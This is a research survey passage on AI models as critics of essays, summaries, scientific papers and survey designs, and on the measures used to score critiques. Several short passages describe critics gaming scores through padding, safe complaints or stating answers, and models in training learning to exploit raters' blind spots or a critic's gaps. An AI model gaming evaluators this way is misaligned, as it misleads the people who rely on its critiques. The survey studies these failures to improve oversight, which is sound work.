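The wrong date is the easiest flaw to confirm, but correcting it would leave the argument just as bad. The missing traffic result is far more serious because it contradicts the conclusion. But the paragraph also leaves out the cost, and a complaint about that would be just as true. The third critique would fit most student essays, so hardly anybody would call it false. That makes it a safe choice for a critic, but it gives the student little idea of what to change.

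Feedback on essays should also help students write better next time. A student can add the traffic result without understanding why it matters, so a better second draft isn't evidence of learning. In experiments on writing tasks, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues found that better-looking critiques don't reliably lead even to better drafts.

### Omissions, real and imagined

*What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo as a critic on 200 meeting summaries, most of them written by older or smaller models. Human annotators marked nine kinds of error and found no errors in 31 of the summaries. Omissions were the most common flaw. GPT-4 Turbo did best when it looked for one kind of error at a time and explained its reasoning. The table shows six of the nine kinds of error.

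| Error | Summaries with the error | GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Important topic missing | 81% | 90% |
| Topic lacks important detail | 79% | 84.5% |
| Invented or distorted content | 62% | 72% |
| Irrelevant content | 51% | 81% |
| Repetition | 48.5% | 95.5% |
| Wrong speaker or unclear reference | 19% | 91.5% |

A program that always reported missing detail would be right 79% of the time, so the model's result for this error is less impressive than it looks. The paper's accuracy figures for all the summaries and for the flawed ones alone imply that the model also wrongly reported missing detail in about 21 of the 31 flawless summaries, but reported repetition in none. This estimate is rough because the paper's figures for language errors are inconsistent with each other. Kirstein and colleagues suggest that the model's standard for completeness was higher than the annotators'.

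Another copy of the model then revised the flawed summaries. The revisions were more relevant, informative, concise and coherent than the originals. The best feedback was the critic's explanation of each error, without a separate plan for the revision. However, a critic that asks for more detail in most flawless summaries could make good summaries worse.

With long documents, critics also report that material is missing when it is there. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers averaged 8,820 words, and most had supplementary files. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction and includes an equation for it. Of the scientists' 260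 comments about the models' weaknesses, 37 were about this kind of mistake. The researchers attribute it to how a model condenses what it has read when the material no longer fits in its memory.

Claims that a paper never mentions something are also harder to check than most critiques. There is no passage to quote as evidence, so a reader may have to search the whole paper to prove such a claim wrong. A critique of the bus paragraph, by contrast, can include the missing sentence from the council's report.

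### True criticisms that don't matter

The criticisms in this study came from the papers' original reviewers and from three models, which could also read the authors' code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported | Number meeting all three standards |
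|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 |

The counts in the last column include some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated 27 of the papers.

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers limited the models to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for people. A reviewer limited to five will leave out minor criticisms, which should raise the share that are significant, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter test for the models. The best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards.

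The models' most common weakness was misjudging what matters in a particular field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated the critique agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at CERN normally keep such details internal. But the models often did tedious checks that people skip. One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper with its code, which the scientist rarely had time to do.

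When two scientists rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they gave the same rating 59.9% of the time. They agreed more often on whether a criticism was correct (85.8%), but most criticisms were correct, so much of that agreement could be due to chance.

### What people and models criticize

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared the contents of human and model-written reviews on a much larger scale. Gemma3-27B, an open model that is weak by current standards, reviewed 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The researchers split these reviews and 46,748 human ones into individual weaknesses and questions, and had a model classify each one. For 600 papers, they also tried an "expert" prompt, which told Gemma to consider, for example, the importance of the research and whether the evidence supported the claims.

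| 600 papers | People | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses concerning ideas, contribution or significance | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 44% | 37% | 31% |

A bare claim scores 1 for depth, and a criticism that deals with counterarguments scores 5. The expert prompt made the model write much longer arguments, which a reader could easily mistake for expertise. But it only slightly changed what the model criticized, and it made the model's questions less useful for guiding revision.

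The percentages don't show how many weaknesses each review listed. Across all the papers, the model listed about 13 per review and people listed about seven. A typical model-written review therefore contained about five weaknesses concerning ideas, contribution or significance, compared with three in a human review. The model also made more complaints about procedure.

These results depend on rather uncertain labels. In the main analysis, Gemma classified its own reviews, and its labels agreed only modestly with people's labels for which criticisms gave reasons. A second model mostly confirmed the direction of the differences. The categories also don't measure whether a criticism is correct.

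Models may favor complaints that are easy to make about any paper. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covers 300 papers from ICLR 2026, the three models criticized insufficient comparisons with existing methods more often than people did, while people more often raised computing costs. A reviewer can ask for another comparison in almost any machine learning paper. The request may be valid, but making it takes less judgment than deciding which comparison would change the conclusion.

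### Conferences that tried it

In late 2025, the AI conference AAAI added one model-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that this took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score and didn't replace any human reviewers.

The organizers received 5,834 survey responses about human and model-written reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the model-written reviews 0.67 points higher than the human-written ones for finding technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising new points, but also 0.38 points higher for overemphasizing minor issues. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the model had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points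 a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it had changed their assessment of the paper.

Participation was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical. Authors favored the model-written reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because those reviews had no scores and so couldn't recommend rejection.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with a planted flaw. It found 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did worst on flaws in how a paper presented its significance, finding 44.8%. An earlier stage that focused on significance had found 53.2% of these, so the final review omitted some flaws that the system had already found.

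ICLR 2025 used models to criticize reviews instead of papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's reviews. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked these for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. It then sent private suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

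Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers preferred the updated version in 89% of 100 comparisons, but the comparisons included only reviews by people who had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected to receive suggestions and 30.8% for the rest, which is not a significant difference.

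Two of the published examples show how reviewers used the advice. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already reported this, so the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset instead. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking how the authors might adapt the method to other visual tasks and what challenges this would involve. This reviewer copied both questions word for word. The questions give the authors something to answer, but they would suit almost any paper that tests a method on only one kind of task.

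### Critiques of study designs

A critique can save more work if researchers get it before collecting their data. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a critic that reviews plans for surveys and behavioral experiments. A model first plays 50 varied participants and reasons through each question. The critic then reads this reasoning for signs that people could interpret a question differently.

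One survey asked how often people thought they had encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. Some simulated participants based their answers on how well they could recognize such content, so the critic objected that the question mixes up exposure to the content with the ability to detect it. A researcher can confirm this problem by rereading the question, even if the simulated participants are unrealistic.

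Four of the researchers rated critiques of this survey from 0 (wrong or out of scope) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results). They labeled a first batch together, then rated more critiques separately and discussed their disagreements after each round. Agreement was still low after the second round. For critiques of errors, kappa rose from 0.48 in the third round to 0.77 in the fourth. For critiques of missed opportunities, such as a question the survey could have included, it rose from 0.71 to 0.85.

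People can therefore learn to agree on how important a critique is, at least within one team. But these raters reached agreement through discussion, and another team might have settled on a different standard. After the fourth round, only one person rated each remaining critique.

Raters gave the critic's reports of errors an average score of 2.44. Reports from Claude Opus 4.6 without simulated participants averaged 2.31, which was not significantly different, and comments from paid participants in a small pilot study averaged 1.53. The simulations mainly helped the critic find more problems. It found 49 important errors that Claude alone missed, and missed 11 that Claude found. The raters had helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

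Twelve other researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. They lowered the critic's severity rating 199 times and raised it 51 times. Some had good reasons that the critic couldn't take into account. For example, one had included an odd question on purpose to amuse people partway through a long survey.

### Wider coverage or more of the same

Models can find problems that human reviewers miss. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that 57.4% of users considered GPT-4's feedback on papers helpful. In the *Nature* study, about 26% of the models' criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists considered 82% of these correct, though they rated fewer of them highly significant than of the criticisms that human reviewers had also made.

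A second model adds much less than a second person does. Two criticisms of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time when they came from different models, compared with about 3% when they came from different people. Part of this difference arises because the models wrote about four criticisms per paper and people wrote about nine, and criticisms from short lists of main concerns are more likely to match than those from long lists. On average, a model's criticism matched roughly 0.9 criticisms in another model's review, and a person's matched roughly 0.3 in another person's. By this measure, the models repeated each other about three times as much as people did, whereas the ratio of the two percentages is six or seven.

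In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that current models shouldn't write reviews at all. They had models review 60 papers and found that Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of them. No phrase was nearly as common in human reviews. This exaggerates the difference, since it compares one model with thousands of people, and a single person may also have favorite phrases.

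Their second objection is that authors can get higher scores from model reviewers without doing better research. A model used the first model-written reviews to make changes to the papers that were meant to be cosmetic, and scores from model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points. If authors learn to write for these reviewers, papers may improve mainly on the points that models readily criticize.

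The best evidence of growing uniformity comes from Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, which compares the problems that reviewers raise instead of their wording. The measure is

overlap = problems in both reviews / problems in the shorter review

If one review of a paper raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average for 2027, down from 6.12 for 2026. In those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a model overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

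Similar wording explains little of that gap. When a model polished or rewrote older human reviews while keeping their points, overlap rose by less than one percentage point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev can't tell how much of that increase came from model use that the detector missed. Models also extracted and matched the problems, and reviewers who use models may differ from those who don't.

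A randomized trial at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, found little effect on other outcomes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban on models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text. Scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under the two policies, and reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the looser one. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a forbidden use. The trial therefore measured the effect of the rules better than the effect of the models, and it didn't measure how much reviews overlapped.

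The loss of variety is modest so far. Three ICLR reviews together still raised 19.0 different problems in 2027, down from 19.9 a year earlier. Overlap can be good if it means more reviewers notice the same serious flaw. The greater danger is that a conference official mistakes the same complaint in three reviews for three independent opinions, when all three reviewers got it from the same model. One clearly labeled model-written review, as at AAAI, avoids this problem and keeps most of the benefit, if the human reviewers form their own views first.

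## How the quality of critiques is measured

Researchers score critiques in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine which critic looks best. Suppose a shop raises the price of an €80 coat by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. A customer buys two coats and uses a €10 voucher. According to a model's answer, the price ends up 5% higher, at €84, so the customer pays €158. In fact, the price rises to €100 and falls back to €80, so the customer pays €150. The table compares three critiques of this answer, using invented results.

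| Critique | Raters who like it best | Names the known error | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The percentages can't be added." | 3 of 10 | yes | 7 of 10 |
| "The customer should pay €150." | 1 of 10 | no | 10 of 10 |
| "The answer should show how 5% leads to €84 and explain why the voucher comes off last." | 6 of 10 | no | 2 of 10 |

Each critique scores highest on one measure. The last one contains only nitpicks, but hurried raters might prefer it because it looks thorough. The critique that gives the price contains everything a model needs to revise the answer, but it explains nothing. A rater who has to judge the answer would probably learn most from the critique about percentages.

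### Ratings and preferences

The simplest method is to ask people whether a critique is helpful, or which of two critiques is better. Saunders and colleagues compared critics this way on answers in which a person had already found a flaw. A critic can do well by sticking to safe complaints, as the accepted remarks about "principals" show. Raters also agreed on only about 75% of comparisons between critiques.

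People also judge reasoning partly by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for errors in models' reasoning about moral questions. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they detected errors, and wrong verdicts led them to report more errors in sound reasoning. A rater who likes an answer may likewise reject a valid critique of it. The participants also missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented facts, so raters may be slow to notice that a critique leaves out the worst flaw.

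Rating several qualities of a critique separately makes it harder for a trivial complaint to score well. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about topics that have no answer key, such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including correctness, centrality (how important the attacked point is to the argument) and strength (how successfully the critique attacks it).

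One critique of an argument for approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is that voters still have reason to vote strategically. Four experts each gave this critique at least 0.96 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall. One of them gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of centrality and strength, 0.34 and 0.32, are almost the same, so Cooper and colleagues recommend using the product instead of either rating alone.

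The dataset largely reflects one person's judgment, because Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques and the other experts rated far fewer. A judge could also match the ratings fairly well from the critiques' style, without following the arguments, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

### Whether the critique names a known flaw

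When researchers know of a flaw in an answer, they can check whether the critique mentions it, as OpenAI did with planted bugs. A model can score well on this check by making many complaints. If each complaint has a 15% chance of identifying the flaw, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten complaints does so is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Researchers therefore need to count false alarms separately. The check also has to be strict, because a critique can point to the right line without correctly explaining what is wrong with it.

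Planted flaws may not resemble the ones models produce. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides long answers with expert annotations in fields including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and law. The experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or marked where it went wrong and usually explained why. Models made all the errors in the main medical collection on their own, while experts deliberately wrote the flawed science solutions.

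Researchers can test separately whether a critic gives the right verdict and whether it finds the same error as an expert. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o gave about as many right verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors. The hardest test used 294 arguments that correctly called a program right or wrong but gave bad reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with 40.1% of them.

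The expert baseline on that test was only 26.4%, so some of the labels may be debatable. Even when Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct science solution next to the flawed one, its choice of first error matched the author's in only 78.5% of cases. A critic that scores below 100% may therefore have found a defensible error that the expert didn't mark.

Errors marked by experts also help researchers explain why assistance fails. If raters with a critic do worse on harder questions, they may be struggling to follow valid critiques, or the critic may be persuading them with false ones. The raters' accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the critic is rewarded for misleading people only in the second. Recchia and colleagues make this argument about debate, and it applies equally to a single critic.

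### Matching a reference critique

Another method compares a critique with one that somebody else has written about the same answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced MetaCritique, which splits a critique into its smallest self-contained claims. Precision (P) is the share of these claims that are true. Recall (R) is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique covers. The overall score is

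F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference contains seven claims. A short critique contains three claims, all true, and covers three of the seven, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 43% and its F1 is 60%. A longer critique contains eight claims, six of them true, and covers five of the seven. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 71% and its F1 is 73%, so it has a higher F1 despite its two false claims.

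This matters because people write shorter critiques. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, human-written critiques averaged 3.31 claims, compared with 8.10 for model-written critiques and 7.02 for the references. The measure also gives every claim the same weight, so pointing out a misspelled word counts as much as pointing out that Minecraft is missing. A critic could raise its precision by adding true but empty statements, such as a description of what the answer contains.

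Li and colleagues, who trained judges on human critiques, use a stricter formula, in which each claim can match only one point on a human checklist:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

The score is 2M/(a + h), where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points the human made. If a critique's five claims fully match three of four human points, M is 3 and the score is 6/9, or 67%. Adding seven unmatched claims lowers it to 6/16, or 38%. The formula discourages padding, but it also penalizes a critique for including a real flaw that the human overlooked.

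*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge model to score each critique as a whole from 1 to 10, with the reference critique fixed at 8. The benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation and programming, and tests whether a model can criticize an answer, compare two answers, correct an answer and judge a critique. A critic that covers the same points as the reference will probably score well, whether or not those points are the important ones.

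Without a reference, a judge can check little more than accuracy. One prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* has the judge assess only whether the critique is accurate and correct. A critic could get the top score under such a prompt by making a single criticism that is accurate but minor.

### Agreement with the right verdict

For questions with known answers, the easiest test is whether the critic correctly judges an answer right or wrong, which is how the 2024 benchmark CriticBench scores critics. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess the critiques to see how well the verdicts indicated the quality of the critiques.

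| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The paper reports that about 30% of low-quality critiques passed the test, but its own figures imply about 86%. Low-quality critiques made up 30.1% of the total, and low-quality critiques with the right verdict made up 26.0%. The reported 30% may instead be the share of passing critiques that were low-quality, which was about 32%. Only 79% of high-quality critiques passed, so in this sample a right verdict was no evidence of a good critique.

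Scoring a critic by its verdicts can also penalize a sound critique. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected 181 of 195 solutions that had the right final answer. A test based on final answers would count every rejection as a mistake, but human reviewers agreed with all eight of the rejections they checked. Eight is too few to establish how many of the 181 were justified. For mathematics, asking the critic to locate the first wrong step reduces this problem, if someone has labeled the steps.

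### Whether a revision gets better

A critique can also be judged by whether it helps a model improve its output. In an early test in 2022, Saunders and colleagues had a model revise its summaries with and without its own critiques. Some summaries had nothing to fix, so the model could keep the original if it had a better critiqueability score than the revision. They then measured how often the result was better than the original.

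Revisions guided by critiques were better than unguided revisions only for large models, and only when the model selected the best of several critiques. Selecting from more critiques seemed to help further, though the results were noisy. Small models did exceptionally badly when they had to accept a revision made with a critique.

Selection may explain much of the advantage of critique-guided revision. When the model wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the best, that revision was at least competitive with critique-guided revision and possibly better. But the model had learned to revise from critiques written by people and had to use its own here, which probably put critiques at a disadvantage.

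RealCritic judges critiques mainly by the corrections that follow them. A critic reads a solution to a mathematics or science question, then writes a critique and a corrected solution, and only the corrected final answer is scored. The benchmark separates self-critique, in which the model starts with its own solution, from cross-critique, in which it starts with one collected earlier from a pool of models. Half of the collected solutions are right, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50% on cross-critique. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over eight sets of questions.

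| Model | Solving alone | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of these models, all now well behind the best ones, made their own solutions worse on average because they fixed few mistakes and changed a larger number of right answers to wrong ones. They fixed many more of the mistakes in the collected solutions than in their own.

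Tang and colleagues present o1-mini, a reasoning model, as the exception, but its average gain of 3.3 points becomes a loss of 2.9 points without two sets of questions where its first score was suspiciously low. On one of them, College Math, it first scored 20.1%, compared with 41.6% for GPT-4o, although it beat GPT-4o on competition problems. Something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered that score.

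The scores for cross-critique also depend heavily on how well a model solves problems. Four of the six models did better when they solved the questions from scratch, so they could have raised their scores by ignoring the solution they were supposed to criticize. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a carefully worded prompt and a check of the outputs. Cross-critique also isn't perfectly separated from self-critique. Qwen2.5-72B contributed solutions to the pool, and the researchers preferred wrong solutions from strong models, so the model probably criticized some of its own mistakes.

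Another shortcut is to state the answer in the critique, for example by writing that the customer should pay €150. The same problem arises when developers train a model by rewarding it for critiques that lead to better revisions.

### Models that judge critiques

Expert judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so most of these measures use a model at some stage. The evaluation becomes circular when models write the reference, compare critiques with it, and also write the critiques being scored.

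In MetaCritique, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and reference critiques, split the critiques into claims and judged each claim. Its judgments were 85% to 89% accurate, about the same as a person's. But recall was measured against GPT-4's reference critiques, so a critic got no credit in recall for finding a flaw that GPT-4 had overlooked. The "gold" scores used to validate the method have the same weakness, because the people who produced them also judged recall against GPT-4's critiques.

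CriticEval reduces the problem by having people revise the references that GPT-4 drafted. Removing these references made GPT-4's scores agree much less with human judgments. GPT-4-turbo still had an advantage when its own critiques were scored, because the references began as its drafts. It scored 7.84 for critiques of single answers, while the next-best model in the main results scored 6.03. GPT-4-turbo may well have been the best critic at the time, but this advantage means the benchmark can't establish how much better it was.

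Researchers also use newer language models to evaluate critiques. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to turn human feedback into checklists and to evaluate the critiques. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether a critic had found the same error as the expert, and they acknowledge that the model may favor certain styles of explanation.

A judge can also accept a critique because it resembles a well-known objection. One argument in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise implies that Bertie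 ought to do whatever she believes he ought to do.

Three experts rated one bad critique at most 0.2 for correctness and 0.1 for strength. Claude Opus 4 gave it 1.0 and 0.9, saying that the argument commits a well-known fallacy. This example doesn't show how often judges fail, because it was one of the model's largest mistakes and the researchers deliberately included critiques that were difficult for model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a related failure, in which a judge restates a debater's claim as if it had checked it. Such a judge can accept a false critique if it sounds specific enough.

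### When the answer key is wrong

Most of the measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes how physicists checked this assumption for six benchmarks. They found errors in 21 of the 56 challenges they examined from CritPt, a collection of advanced physics problems, and repaired 19 and excluded two. They didn't have the official answers, so the errors they found were mostly flaws in the questions. For example, one challenge asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four.

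GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 32.3% on all 70 challenges to 87.5% on the 54 that remained. Most of this rise didn't come from the repairs, since the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 unrepaired challenges when the researchers graded it against solutions the experts had derived themselves.

Other benchmarks had wrong answer keys. One question from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, asks for the value of

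(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

where the angles are those between stars in an observer's sky. The official answer was −√2, but the right one is 2 − √2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the fraction can be negative, and −√2 is impossible. A critic that accepts 2 − √2 loses a point under the official key, while one that invents an error in it gains a point. Developers who trained a critic on such labels would be rewarding fabricated flaws.

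Errors in a benchmark's labels distort a strong critic's score more than a weak one's. Suppose 10% of the right-or-wrong labels are false, and a critic's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. A critic that judges 70% of answers correctly disagrees with the labels in 34% of cases and is right in about a fifth of those. One that judges 98% correctly disagrees in 11.6% of cases and is right in more than four fifths of them. Counting every disagreement as the critic's mistake is therefore reasonable only when the critic is weak.

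In four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong repeatedly or, in two cases, once, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that matched the model's answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, they attributed 86 of 98 such questions to a faulty question or key and only eight to the model. The reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have influenced them, and two reviewers of the same question agreed on its classification only 71% of the time.

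The benchmark by Marro and colleagues relies on critics instead of an answer key. This avoids the problem of wrong answers in the key, but a flaw that all the critics miss goes uncorrected.

### Whether people judge better, and whether training improves

For critics that assist raters, a more relevant measure is whether raters judge answers more accurately with critiques than without. A bad critic can still do well on this measure if most answers are flawed. Suppose 80% are flawed and raters working alone judge 70% of answers correctly. A critic that persuades them to reject every answer raises their accuracy to 80%. If half the answers were flawed, the same critic would lower it to 50%. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for flawed and sound answers.

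In RLHF, better judgments matter only if they lead to a better model. The decisive test is to collect ratings of the same answers with and without critiques, train one model on each set, and compare the models. Saunders and colleagues left training on assisted ratings as a next step. They instead used critiques to choose between existing answers, which checks the training signal without training a model. This is a less demanding test of the critic, because a model in training has many chances to learn which flaws the critic misses.

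The full test takes a lot of work because it needs two sets of ratings and at least two training runs. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If experts prefer the model trained on assisted ratings in 52% of n comparisons, the standard error of that figure is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 2,500 comparisons for the gap between 52% and 50% to be twice the standard error. At ten minutes each, that is more than 400 hours of expert time for one pair of models, and repeating the training could give a different result by chance.

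Deciding who should compare the finished models is also hard. Ordinary raters may prefer the model that has learned to exploit their blind spots. Experts or an answer key would be more reliable, but a developer with reliable answers for a task can train on them directly and doesn't need assisted raters. The test is therefore most useful on tasks where researchers know the answers and hide them from the raters.

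*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar test with model judges instead of people. It compares judges partly by how well models perform after training on their judgments. Judges that gave a verdict and then a critique produced the best-performing models and were the most accurate in five of eight settings. Judges that gave only a verdict were more consistent when asked repeatedly, so a comparison based on consistency alone would have favored them.
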